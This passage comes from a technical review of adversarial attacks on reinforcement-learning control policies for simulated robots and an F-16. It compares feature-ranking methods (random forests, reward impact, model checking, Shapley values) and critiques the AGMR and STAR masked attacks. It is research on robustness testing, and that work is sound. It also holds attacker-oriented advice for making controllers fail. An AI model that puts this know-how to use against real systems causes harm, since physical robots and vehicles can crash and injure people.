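| Helicopter, DDPG | 28 | Benchmark's range | 0.00% | 0.26% |
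| F-16, PPO | 16 | Benchmark's range | 0.01% | 2.60% |

The Humanoid is the only system whose features Xiong and colleagues say they reduced, so this table is evidence about guided search, not feature selection.

Guidance raised the failure rate for every system. Among the robots in the table, it multiplied the rate by anywhere from 1.2 for the Hopper's TRPO policy to 26 for the HalfCheetah's A2C policy. The number of features doesn't explain this range. The Hopper's PPO and TRPO policies control the same body with the same 12 features and the same ε, yet guidance multiplied the failure rate by 13 for PPO and 1.2 for TRPO. Runs from the same state are correlated, so the small difference for TRPO may not be a real gain.

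The factors for the pendulum, the four-car platoon and the F-16 are in the hundreds but very uncertain, because a random rate of 0.01% is only about four failures in 40,000 runs.

These percentages understate the failure rate of the guided trials, because a quarter of the runs in each guided attack are random. If those runs fail at the random rate, the 30 guided trials for the HalfCheetah's ACKTR policy failed about 19% of the time, rather than 14.54%.

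Rates for different robots aren't comparable, because the researchers set each robot's budget, ε, based on its most robust policy and used the same ε for its other policies. The HalfCheetah's ε was 20 times the Hopper's.

### How a forest ranks the features

A decision tree splits runs into groups with yes-or-no tests, such as whether the robot's height is below some value. At each split, the training algorithm selects the test that produces the purest groups. With two labels, the Gini impurity of a group is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of unsafe runs. It is 0 when all runs have the same label and 0.5 when they are evenly divided.

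Suppose 20 of 100 runs are unsafe, so the impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The tree compares two questions:

- **Is the height low?** There are 25 low runs, 15 of them unsafe, with an impurity of 0.48. The other 75 include five unsafe runs and have an impurity of 0.124. The weighted average is 0.213, a decrease of 0.107.
- **Is the knee bent?** This gives two groups of 50, with 12 and eight unsafe runs. The weighted average is 0.317, a decrease of only 0.003.

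The tree first splits the runs by height, then splits the 25 low runs by how fast the torso is tipping forward. Of the 15 fast ones, 14 are unsafe, compared with one of the ten slow ones. This second split reduces impurity in the group from 0.48 to 0.147, a decrease of 0.333. Because the group contains only a quarter of the runs, the weighted decrease is 0.25 × 0.333 = 0.083. In this tree, height has an importance of 0.107, tipping speed 0.083 and the knee zero.

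A feature's mean decrease in impurity is the sum of these weighted decreases within each tree, averaged over all the trees. The trees differ because each uses a random sample of the runs and considers only a random subset of the features at each question.

Xiong and colleagues kept the top 20% of the Humanoid's features and singled out height as closely related to safety, since the safety rule is about height. For the F-16, the three most important features were, in order, airspeed, pitch angle and "attitude". The last is probably a misprint for altitude, because the model has no variable called attitude.

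### What is the forest learning to predict?

The method's description doesn't specify which numbers the forest receives from each safe or unsafe trajectory it trains on. There are at least three possibilities, and they would give different rankings.

If the forest were trained on every state after the perturbation, many states from unsafe runs would come from a robot that was already falling. Height would then rank among the most important features because a falling robot is low, even if changing the initial height had no effect.

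The forest could instead receive only the perturbed starting states. Those come from different moments in the walk. A joint angle may vary by several tenths of a radian during a stride, while the attack changes it by at most 0.001 radians. If the Humanoid tends to fall when an attack begins with its left knee bent, the forest would rank the knee angle highly because it identifies a vulnerable moment, even if perturbing the knee had no effect.

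The third option is to train on the perturbation, the difference between the perturbed state and the original. This most closely matches the attacker's question of what to change. The forest can still miss a feature that matters only at certain moments, unless it also receives the time or the original state as input.

### When impurity gives the wrong ranking

Even with the right inputs, a feature's importance is not the same as its usefulness to an attacker. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proves that when inputs are independent and their effects add up, a feature's importance, measured by mean decrease in impurity, approaches the variance it contributes to the output. For a weighted sum of inputs with equal ranges, this variance is proportional to the square of the feature's weight.

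Because importance scales with the square of a feature's effect, the eight strong features in the previous section's 40-feature example hold 8/8.32, or 96%, of the total importance but only 71% of the full attack's strength under an L∞ limit. An attacker who keeps features until they cover most of the importance may give up more strength than expected.

Falls probably also depend on combinations of features, such as a low torso that is tipping forward. When Scornet multiplied the inputs instead of adding them, the same feature's importance differed between two equally valid trees, even with unlimited data. Averaging over many trees reduces this problem.

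Correlated features are harder to deal with. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome equal to the sum of two features plus noise, along with three irrelevant features. The two real causes had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.8. The forest ranked all three irrelevant features above the real causes because each irrelevant feature had a higher covariance with the outcome (0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6) than each cause did (1 + 0.5 = 1.5). Similarly, a robot's torso height depends on the hip, knee and ankle angles together, so it might outrank the joints even if the joints were causing the falls.

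Correlation can also lower a feature's rank. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), features that carry the same information split the importance of that information between them. If six leg measurements split an importance of 0.12 equally, each gets 0.02, and a single unrelated feature with 0.03 ranks above all of them. A strict cutoff could then discard all six leg measurements.

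Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, propose measuring a feature's importance after removing the other features correlated with it. They tried this on measurements of wheat kernels, including compactness, which is calculated from area and perimeter. An ordinary forest gave compactness almost no importance, and the correction raised its score somewhat. Their method measures the loss of prediction accuracy rather than the decrease in impurity, so an attacker would have to retrain the forest for each feature.

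Random perturbations avoid most of the correlation problem because the attack draws each feature's change independently, whereas guided trials concentrate on promising regions. An attacker could therefore train the forest only on the ten random trials per state. A 1,000-step Humanoid run would give 10,000 such trials but only about 38 failures at the random rate, which is very few for ranking 47 features. Including the guided trials should add failures, but it would also add correlated inputs.

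With so few failures, deep trees are a further risk. Splitting until every group is pure removes all the initial impurity, and the importance measure attributes that reduction to the features even if none of them has any effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that the importance wrongly given to irrelevant features is roughly inversely proportional to the minimum group size. Requiring at least 50 runs per group instead of five would cut it about tenfold. They also recalculate importance using the data left out of each tree's random sample, which improved the detection of relevant features in their tests.

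Xiong and colleagues don't give the depth of their ranking forest. They also trained a separate forest to detect unsafe Hopper states, and its trees were up to 50 levels deep. A ranking forest with similar settings would be vulnerable to this bias.

### Weak policy or unavoidable crash?

A feature can also rank highly because it is physically tied to the failure, whatever the policy does. The F-16 starts in a steep dive, with its nose 65 to 73 degrees below the horizon, at 491 to 545 feet per second and an altitude of 3,272 to 3,636 feet. If it kept flying in the direction of its nose, it would hit the ground after 6.3 to 8.1 seconds. That time depends on airspeed, pitch angle and altitude, the three features the forest ranked highest (if "attitude" does mean altitude). The ranking may therefore reflect which features determine the time available to recover, rather than which ones this policy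 handles badly.

That distinction matters to an engineer who hopes to fix the policy, because retraining cannot help if the jet is too low to pull up. It does not matter to an attacker who only wants crashes.

Running a second policy from the same perturbed states can help separate the victim's own weaknesses from states where any policy would fail. Xiong and colleagues did this, though not to check their rankings. On Hopper, the PPO policy failed from only 13% of the states that made the A2C policy fail. PPO survived the other 87%, so those failures reflect A2C's own weaknesses. A2C failed from 98% of the states that made PPO fail, either because no policy could recover from them or because A2C may be the weaker policy. Training a forest only on failures from states that another policy survives would give a ranking that better reflects the victim's own weaknesses.

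### The cost of the first attack

The first attack has to find failures while searching all the features, which is the problem feature selection is meant to solve. If it finds none, every run has the same label, the impurity is zero from the start, and the forest can't rank the features. Random search would often find almost no failures. For the helicopter, 40,000 random runs produced at most one or two.

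Guided search can still find failures when it covers many inputs. Ghosh and colleagues tested a simulated car that uses 100 sensor readings to brake for an obstacle, all of which the attack could change. In 250 trials, guided search over all 100 readings found more failures on average than random testing. However, the car had a simple linear controller, and the search may be much harder for a walking robot.

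Even without finding any failures, an attacker could rank features by training the forest to predict the safety score instead of the label. The splits then reduce the variance of the scores instead of Gini impurity, and near misses become useful. But the features that make a safe robot dip slightly may not be the ones that make it fall.

The total number of trials should include those used by the first attack. If the first attack covers one 1,000-step run in full, it uses 40,000 trials, as many as the second attack on that run, so reporting only the second attack's success rate would leave out half the trials. The extra trials are easier to justify when the attacker reuses the ranking. Over ten runs, they add only 10% to the number used by the second attack. The ranking also carries information from one state to the next, whereas the search as described starts again at every state.

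Attacking the Humanoid with nine randomly chosen features, then comparing the result with the attack on the forest's nine, would test whether the ranking is worth the effort. Both searches would have the same number of dimensions, so any difference would come from the choice of features. Xiong and colleagues varied how many features they kept but did not report this comparison. A random set of nine would include height only 19% of the time, so a second control could use height plus eight random features, in case height alone accounts for most of the gain.

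## Other ways to measure a feature's influence

A random forest estimates a feature's influence from how well the feature separates safe runs from unsafe ones. A more direct way is to change the feature and measure what happens. Researchers have measured the effect on the policy's return, on the probability of an event such as a collision, and on the action the policy chooses. Most of them falsified the policy's observations, but Xiong and colleagues shifted the robot's body.

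### Lost return

Chan, Wang and Yeung (2020), in *Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning with Static Reward Impact Map*, rank features by how much return the policy loses. The attacker runs the policy for whole episodes, falsifying the same feature at every step, and compares the result with unperturbed episodes:

impact of feature i = average return without an attack − average return with feature i under attack

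The static reward impact map contains one of these values for each feature. The attacker then perturbs only the feature with the highest value.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão et al., 2022) uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which perturbs a feature by ε in the direction of its slope, so the attacker needs the policy's gradients. For images, the attacker can also perturb a small window of neighboring pixels together.

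Chan and colleagues tried this on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy highway. The pixels with the highest impact lay along the chicken's path. Gross and colleagues measured each pixel's impact 300 times in a simplified version of the game and found the same pattern.

*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists the slowness of building the map as a limitation of the method. Running 300 episodes for each of the 44 numbers in the Humanoid policy's input would take 13,200 episodes. Using far fewer would make the ranking unreliable. Suppose all 44 features are equally influential and the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.328, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on a four-legged robot. With ten episodes per feature, the top feature would appear to reduce the return by about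 0.23 more than the average feature, purely by chance. With 300 episodes per feature, the gap would shrink to about 0.04.

Running whole episodes lets the measurement include delayed effects and any recovery by the policy. But each feature gets a single score for the entire run, so the map doesn't show when an attacker should switch from one feature to another.

### The probability of a specific event

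Since a robot can fall without losing much return, an attacker may prefer to measure the failure itself. Gross and colleagues define the property impact of a feature fᵢ as

PI(fᵢ) = |P(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)|

where φ is an event such as a collision within the first 100 steps. P(φ) is its probability without an attack, and Pᵢ(φ) is its probability when FGSM perturbs fᵢ at every step.

They calculate both probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from sample runs. This requires a model of the environment that gives the probability of every possible transition. A program called a model checker then works as follows:

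1. It feeds the initial state to the policy and gets an action.
2. It adds every state that this action could lead to, along with the probability of reaching it.
3. It repeats both steps for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. It solves the resulting network of states for the probability of the event.

To get Pᵢ(φ), the checker repeats the procedure but gives the policy the falsified state each time, while the transitions still follow the true state.

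The definition takes an absolute value, so a feature ranks just as highly whether falsifying it causes collisions or prevents them. An attacker should keep the sign to tell the two cases apart.

Besides Freeway, Gross and colleagues tested a taxi with limited fuel, an agent avoiding two moving obstacles on a grid, the controller of a small electricity grid and a stock trader. The table shows how much each attack changed the probability of an event. The "best attack" column comes from a separate exact check, explained below.

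| Event | Feature and ε | FGSM on this feature | Best attack on this feature | FGSM on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi keeps driving with a passenger and never finishes the job | "Done" flag, 1 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Taxi keeps driving without a passenger and never finishes the job | "Done" flag, 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel level, 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
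| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Vertical position, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | Obstacle's horizontal position, 1 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | Non-renewable output, 1 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price, 1 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

A feature's score depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. Attacking the selling price with FGSM raised the trader's probability of bankruptcy by only 0.08, while the best attack on the same feature raised it by 0.81. An attacker relying on the FGSM score might therefore discard the feature. FGSM tries to change the policy's immediate action, and the new action may not lead to bankruptcy.

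Perturbing every feature with FGSM was sometimes less effective than perturbing one. Since adding features never weakens the best possible attack, these results are failures of FGSM. Gross and colleagues found that single-feature attacks did better when the event the attacker wants to cause requires the policy to get some decisions right. For example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger before it can run out of fuel with one on board, and the policy may never get that far if every feature is perturbed.

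### Checking every possible change to one feature

For the exact check, the features have to be whole numbers. With ε = 1, a feature then has at most three possible readings in each state: the true value, one below it and one above it. The checker feeds each of them to the policy and collects the resulting actions:

Ω(s) = {π(s′) : s′ differs from s only in feature fᵢ, and by at most ε}

The attacker can make the policy take any action in Ω(s) by choosing the right reading. The checker finds the action in each state that makes the event most likely over the whole run. Gross and colleagues call a policy robust if no such attack changes the event's probability by more than a chosen tolerance α.

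One example is an agent that moves among five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and normally never reaches position 2. With ε = 1, the check finds an attack that makes the agent reach position 2 every time. The attacker only has to add 1 to the reading when the agent is at position 1.

If the check gives zero, no attack of that size on that feature can change the probability. For example, the second row of the table shows that falsifying the "done" flag by 1 can never cause that failure. An ordinary search that found no attack couldn't prove this. However, the check covers only one feature at a time, so harmful combinations of features may still exist.

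The check took between 2 and 65 seconds on a laptop. For the collision, it was faster than calculating the property impact, which took 213 seconds. Memory is a tighter limit than time, because the attacker may have several actions to choose from in each state, so the checker has to store more states and transitions than it does for a single fixed attack.

A walking robot has far too many states to check this way. Its features are continuous, and a grid with steps of 0.001 would have 1,000 values for a feature that varies by one unit. Forty-seven such features have 10¹⁴¹ possible combinations. The checker has to cover only the states that the robot can reach, but if the attacker has just two effective choices at each step, the robot could reach about a trillion different states after 40 steps.

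An attacker could still estimate property impact for the Humanoid by falsifying one feature throughout each run and counting the falls. Measuring a failure rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take 9,900 runs per feature, or about 436,000 for all 44.

The ranking may also change if the victim's owner retrains the policy. Gross and colleagues retrained the taxi's policy against attacks on the "done" flag, which reduced that feature's impact from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of every other feature rose to 1.

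### Shapley values

An attacker can avoid most of these runs by measuring only how a feature affects the policy's action. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by averaging a feature's effect over all the possible sets of other features. Let v(C) be the policy's output when it knows only the features in the set C. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

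where the sum covers every set C that doesn't contain i. If the features are revealed to the policy one at a time in random order, φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i is revealed.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a self-driving car that reads road signs. At the first junction, the sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. Suppose the policy follows the arrow if it's visible and otherwise turns at random. The probability of turning right is 1 with both features or only the arrow, and 0.5 with only the distance or nothing. The Shapley values are:

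- **Direction:** ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
- **Distance:** ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Suppose a different policy turns right if either the arrow or the 10-mile distance is visible. Each feature then gets ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25. A test that hid one feature at a time would miss both, because the remaining feature is enough to make the policy turn right.

For a robot, v is usually the average action the policy would take. The Humanoid's action has 17 torques, so each feature has 17 Shapley values, which the attacker must combine into one score. An exact calculation would also cover 2⁴⁴ sets of features, about 18 trillion, for every state. Software therefore samples these sets, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. This takes many queries to the policy but no extra runs of the robot.

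### What does the policy do without a feature?

A trained policy needs a value for every input, so the calculation needs a rule for filling in the unknown ones. Beechey and colleagues mainly use values that typically occur together with the known features. This can give credit to a feature that the policy doesn't use. If the action depends only on x₁, but x₂ is correlated with x₁, knowing x₂ helps predict the action, so x₂ gets a nonzero score even though falsifying it would not change the action.

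The alternative is to draw the unknown values independently of the known ones, which gives ignored features a score of zero. Beechey and colleagues object that this can produce combinations that never occur, such as a bent knee with the foot position of a straight leg. This seems to matter less for an attacker, because falsifying one sensor creates the same kind of inconsistency.

Under either rule, the replacement values can be much further from the true reading than ε allows. Suppose a policy computes a torque as a weighted sum of its readings. With the second rule, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from its average:

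| Feature | Weight | Typical distance from average | Typical Shapley value | Torque change at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee angle | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Body tilt | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The knee angle's Shapley value is four times the tilt's, but falsifying the tilt changes the torque five times as much as falsifying the knee angle. To get a ranking suited to a small budget, the attacker could draw replacement values only from within ε of the true reading.

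Averaging over a whole run can also hide features that matter only at certain moments. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of industrial air compressors, therefore calculates Shapley values at each time step. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a related measure based on gradients and found large shifts in feature importance over time in a simulated four-legged robot. When the robot recovered from a fall, its orientation mattered most while it was flipping over, and its joint positions did once it was standing.

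### A different action may cost nothing

In the road-sign example, both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes. The car gets −1 for each action and 10 for arriving, so its return is 8 whichever way it turns. The arrow's Shapley value is 0.5 for the action but zero for the return. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car's return is 9 if it can see the arrow and 4 on average if it turns at random, so the arrow's Shapley value for the return is 5.

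An attacker could use the critic's predictions of future reward instead of running full episodes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes such an attack, which needs only one backward pass through the critic. But *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) points out that Shapley values for a critic's output explain only the prediction. The critic predicts the return of the original policy and doesn't account for how the policy would behave with a feature missing. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly treats the action, the actual expected return and the predicted return as three separate quantities.

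In a robot, the effect of falsifying a feature depends largely on whether the errors accumulate. Suppose the policy corrects 10% of any deviation from the robot's normal posture at each step. If falsifying one feature pushes the body by 1 unit in alternating directions, the pushes mostly cancel and the size of the deviation settles at about 0.53. If falsifying another feature pushes the body by only 0.2 but always in the same direction, the deviation grows to 2. A ranking based on the size of the action change would put the first feature well above the second, although the second causes almost four times as much deviation.

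Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, report a result that fits this pattern. They compared several attacks on the camera images of a simulated walking robot. One attack, whose perturbations varied greatly from frame to frame, changed the actions by 0.753 on their scale but cut the reward by only 1.84%. Another, which used the same perturbation in every frame, changed the actions by 1.000 and cut the reward by 23.25%. The attacks differed in other ways too, so the steadiness of the perturbation may not fully explain the result. In Crafter, a survival game, the attack that changed the actions most cut the reward by only 9.90%, although larger action changes came with larger losses on the other two tasks.

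Changing the action as much as possible can still be a good strategy. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) presents an attack that maximizes the difference between the policy's original and perturbed action probabilities. On average, it reduced reward by 18.67% more than the best competing attack.

### Do high scores predict real damage?

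*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct recent test. It averaged each feature's absolute Shapley values over many states in four simulated tasks, including the Hopper and a two-legged walker, and then perturbed each feature separately. Features with higher Shapley values generally had larger effects, while some low-ranked features of the two robots scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

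This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test the attacks on fixed policies discussed here. The attacker had interfered with the victim's training and could set the feature to any valid value instead of staying within a small ε. The effect score combined how often the policy took the attacker's chosen action with how well it performed normally, so it did not measure falls. Li and colleagues report no correlation coefficient.

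*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) tests whether gradients can identify which observations an agent's actions affect when some of the others are distractors that only vary along with them. About half the features the gradients selected were distractors. The gradients came from a learned model of the environment rather than a policy, but a ranking of a policy's inputs could contain similar errors if it relied on correlations in recorded data.

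Other studies test their rankings by retraining. Yu and colleagues ranked 64 inputs to their robot's policy and found that joint positions, body orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity together accounted for about 80% of the total importance. New policies trained on only these four types of input performed about as well as policies trained on all 64 inputs. *Acrobotics* (2025) replaced groups of a four-legged robot's inputs with zeros during training. Performance fell fastest without linear velocity, joint positions or the previous action.

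These experiments show which information a robot needs to learn to walk, which is useful for choosing sensors, but not which readings an attacker should falsify. A new policy trained without joint velocities can learn to infer them from successive joint positions, while a robot whose existing policy relies on velocity readings may fall when those readings are wrong. Newer work still doesn't show which readings to falsify. *ReShap* (2026) calculates Shapley values for a policy's actions, then builds a simpler model of the policy and evaluates that model by its return and by how well it reproduces the original policy's actions.

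### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What the attacker needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static reward impact | Policy gradients and rewards | Many episodes per feature | Failures that barely reduce return |
| Property impact | Policy gradients and an exact model of the environment | Two model-checking calculations for the first feature, one for each further feature | Damage that a better attack on the same feature would do |
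| Exact single-feature check | Policy queries and an exact model of the environment | Memory for every reachable state | Attacks that need several features |
| Shapley values for the action | Policy queries and typical observations | Many queries per state | Recovery and accumulating errors |

The first two measures can work without gradients if the attacker replaces FGSM with an attack that doesn't use them. A random forest needs even less access because it uses only recorded runs and their outcomes, but its scores are the least direct evidence of what a perturbation would do.

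For a robot as complex as the Humanoid, a reasonable compromise would be to shortlist features by their Shapley values and then measure the damage in full episodes. Testing 15 features for 300 episodes each would take 4,500 episodes instead of 13,200. The shortlist could miss a feature with a small but steady effect on the action, so the attacker should also test a few low-ranked features.

This shortcut works only for false readings, because Shapley values for the action leave out the direct physical effect of shifting the robot's body. Ranking features for attacks that shift the body still requires running the simulation.

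## Learned masks that weight features at each step

A ranking averaged over a whole run gives the attacker one fixed list of features, but a walking robot may be most vulnerable through its body tilt at one moment and through a knee angle at the next. Two white-box observation attacks from 2025 choose features again at every step. The first is AGMR (Adaptive Gradient-Masked Reinforcement), the learned-mask attack by Zhang and colleagues. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related attack from largely the same group, called STAR (Selective State-Aware Reinforcement).

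### Scaling a sign-gradient step

At each step, a neural network reads the robot's state s and outputs a mask M, which has a 1 for every feature the attack favors and a 0 for every other. The attack then turns this into a soft mask:

M_soft = βM + (1 − β)(1 − M)

Favored features get a weight of β and the others get 1 − β. With β = 1, the attack would change only the favored features, and with β = 0.5, it would weight all features equally.

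The soft mask scales an ordinary sign-gradient step:

δ = ε · M_soft · sign(∇J(s′, a))

Here J is the attacker's loss, as before, and a is the policy's original action. The attack computes the slopes at s′, the true state plus a little random noise, because a loss that measures the change in action has no slope at the true state. The mask only sets which of two sizes of change each feature gets, so it can't reverse the direction of a change.

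AGMR recalculates β at every step:

β = σ(x), with x = ḡ₁ / (ḡ₁ + ḡ₀) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where ḡ₁ is the average size of the slopes of the favored features and ḡ₀ is the average for the others. (The averages can use other norms, but plain ones are enough here.)

Take four features and ε = 0.1, and suppose the mask favors the tilt and the left knee:

| Feature | Slope of J | Mask | Weight | Change to the reading |
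|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body height | 0.3 | 0 | 0.31 | +0.031 |
| Forward tilt | −0.9 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.069 |
| Left knee angle | 0.7 | 1 | 0.69 | +0.069 |
| Right knee angle | −0.1 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.031 |

The average slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, so x = 0.8 and β = 0.69. Height has three times the slope of the right knee, but both change by the same amount because only the sign of the slope matters within each group. A plain sign-gradient attack would move all four readings by 0.1.

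Half a stride later, the network might favor the tilt and the right knee instead. If the two groups then had equal average slopes, x would be 0.5 and β would be 0.62, so the favored readings would change by 0.062 and the others by 0.038.

### Training the mask against long-run return

The victim policy stays fixed, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and train the mask by reinforcement learning. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. Training repeats four steps:

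1. Run the victim under attack and record its rewards.
2. For each moment in the run, add up the discounted rewards the victim earned from then on.
3. Train a second network to predict this return from the state.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. If the result, called the advantage, is negative, make the mask used at that moment more likely.

For example, suppose the second network predicted a return of 80. If the victim earned only 60 after the attacker applied a certain mask, the advantage is −20, and the attacker should use that mask more often in similar states. If the victim earned 90, the attacker should use it less.

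This lets the attacker attribute a fall to a mask applied much earlier. The victim's discount factor is 0.998, and if the attacker uses the same one, a reward lost 200 steps later still counts 67% as much as one lost immediately.

Anyone reimplementing AGMR will have to fill a gap in the published algorithm. The printed update minimizes the average of the recorded advantages, but by then these are fixed numbers that don't depend on the mask network. The usual solution is to multiply each advantage by the log-probability of the mask the network chose, and the researchers presumably did something similar.

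Unlike feature selection, the mask doesn't make the search smaller. With 34 features, the network can choose from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) masks at each step.

### Does AGMR select features?

As published, the mask never drops a feature from the attack or gives one the full ε. The sigmoid's input x is a share of a total, so it lies between 0 and 1, and β therefore lies between σ(0) = 0.50 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A favored feature moves by 50% to 73% of ε and every other feature by 27% to 50%, so a favored feature moves at most e (about 2.7) times as far as one that isn't favored.

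Zhang and colleagues write that β approaches 1 when the favored features have much larger slopes, but this formula can't produce values that high. They also want β to be small early in training, when the mask is often wrong, and large later. With a random mask, the two groups would have similar slopes on average, so β would start at about 0.62 and could grow only a little. Without the sigmoid, β would behave as they describe, because x itself approaches 1. Their code may differ from the printed formula.

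AGMR is therefore better described as weighting features. By the measure used for the Humanoid, it always keeps 100% of the features, so its results don't show what happens when an attacker leaves most features unchanged.

The formula also leaves unclear how AGMR could beat a plain sign-gradient attack. The researchers don't state which norm limits the perturbation. If ε applies to each feature separately, AGMR changes every feature by less than the plain attack does, so it can do more damage only if some of the plain attack's changes help the victim. This is possible because the directions of those changes are based on the policy's immediate action, not its long-run return.

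Suppose that moving each reading by the full ε in its sign-gradient direction would cost the victim 10 points of return for the tilt, 6 for the left knee and 0 for the right knee, while the false height reading makes the robot walk more carefully and gains it 8. If these effects scale with the size of the change and add up, the total losses are:

- **Plain sign-gradient attack:** 10 + 6 + 0 − 8 = 8
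- **AGMR with β = 0.69:** 0.69 × 16 − 0.31 × 8 = 8.6
- **A hard mask that changes only the tilt and left knee:** 10 + 6 = 16

The soft mask does only slightly more damage than no mask, while selecting only the harmful changes doubles the damage. Under the same assumptions, with the mask favoring exactly the harmful changes, a soft mask does more damage than no mask only if the helpful changes offset more than (1 − β)/β of the damage from the harmful ones. Even at AGMR's highest β, this threshold is 37%.

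An L2 limit would be more favorable to concentration, but AGMR's formula has no step that rescales the perturbation to use up the budget.

### AGMR on a four-legged robot

Zhang and colleagues tested AGMR on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Its policy takes 34 inputs: the height of the body, three for its orientation, six for its linear and angular velocity, and an angle and a velocity for each joint. They set ε to 0.125 for every attack and ran ten episodes per setting, each lasting up to 400 steps, or four seconds. The table gives the mean reward, its standard deviation and the number of falls. R+FGSM, a sign-gradient attack that starts from a randomly shifted state, is the baseline most similar to AGMR with the mask removed.

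| Terrain | No attack | R+FGSM | Best baseline by reward | AGMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.975, no falls | 0.833 ± 0.220, 2 falls | 0.777 ± 0.197, 4 falls | 0.623 ± 0.328, 4 falls |
| Hills | 0.920, no falls | 0.815 ± 0.053, 2 falls | 0.769 ± 0.207, 2 falls | 0.698 ± 0.181, 3 falls |
| Obstacles | 0.881, no falls | 0.811 ± 0.017, no falls | 0.588 ± 0.458, 2 falls | 0.486 ± 0.572, 3 falls |

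AGMR produced the lowest mean reward on all three terrains, but with ten episodes the differences are hard to tell from chance. The gap to the best baseline is about 1.3 standard errors on flat ground, 0.8 on the hills and 0.4 among the obstacles. This comparison is demanding, because the best of nine baselines probably did well partly by luck. The gap to R+FGSM is between 1.7 and 2.0 standard errors on every terrain, which is better evidence that the mask helps, though the two attacks may differ in other ways, such as how much noise they use.

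On flat ground, AGMR slowed the robot more than the best baseline did but did not make it fall more often. The reward pays 0.3 points per meter per second of forward speed, up to 4 meters per second, and subtracts a small penalty for torque. Average speed dropped from 3.70 meters per second without an attack to 2.16 under AGMR and 2.85 under the best baseline.

An ablation normally removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes, but the study's ablation varies only the budget ε. AGMR beat two strong baselines at every budget, but the researchers never tested it without the mask or compared it with a trained attacker that has no mask. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) already includes such an attacker, whose perturbation is the output of a neural network. Schott and colleagues keep the gradient's direction but learn one overall magnitude for each state.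 Their attack would make a useful comparison because it lacks only the weighting by feature. The baselines also leave out the group's own unmasked attack, from *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*.

Another useful control would replace the learned mask with random masks that favor the same number of features. If AGMR did no better than these random masks, its advantage would have to come from something other than finding the right features. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) uses a similar control for an attack that removes some of the available actions from an agent playing a simplified form of poker. Its random masks cover exactly as many game situations as the learned mask.

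### Retraining the victim against AGMR

An attack can also help make a policy more robust. Zhang and colleagues trained the ANYmal's policy for another 200 steps while AGMR attacked it at ε = 0.125, then tested it against the baseline attacks. On flat ground, the retrained policy lost less than 0.05 of reward under each attack, while the original lost about 0.2 under the strongest. Among the obstacles, retraining reduced the loss from nearly 0.3 in the worst cases to under 0.1.

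Training against AGMR also made the policy more robust to attacks it hadn't trained on. It isn't clear whether the mask caused this, since the researchers don't report retraining a second copy of the policy against an unmasked attack. They also don't report training a new AGMR attacker against the retrained policy, so they may have missed new weaknesses.

### STAR and the wheeled robot

Zhang and colleagues motivate STAR with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all features, the robot strayed a little but reached the goal. When they concentrated the same budget on what lay in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never arrived.

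The example is an intuitive illustration, but it shows only one path for each strategy, and the researchers chose the front themselves instead of having the attack find it. A test that concentrated the budget on the rear would have helped show whether the front matters or whether any concentration works.

The front readings may also have received larger errors than in the even attack, as an L2 limit would allow. Zhang and colleagues note that such limits are common in this robot's environment. By contrast, STAR's soft mask moves every feature less than a plain sign-gradient attack with the same ε would. It uses AGMR's formula, but with β fixed at 0.75 in the experiments, so favored features move by 0.75ε and the rest by 0.25ε.

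### The information objective

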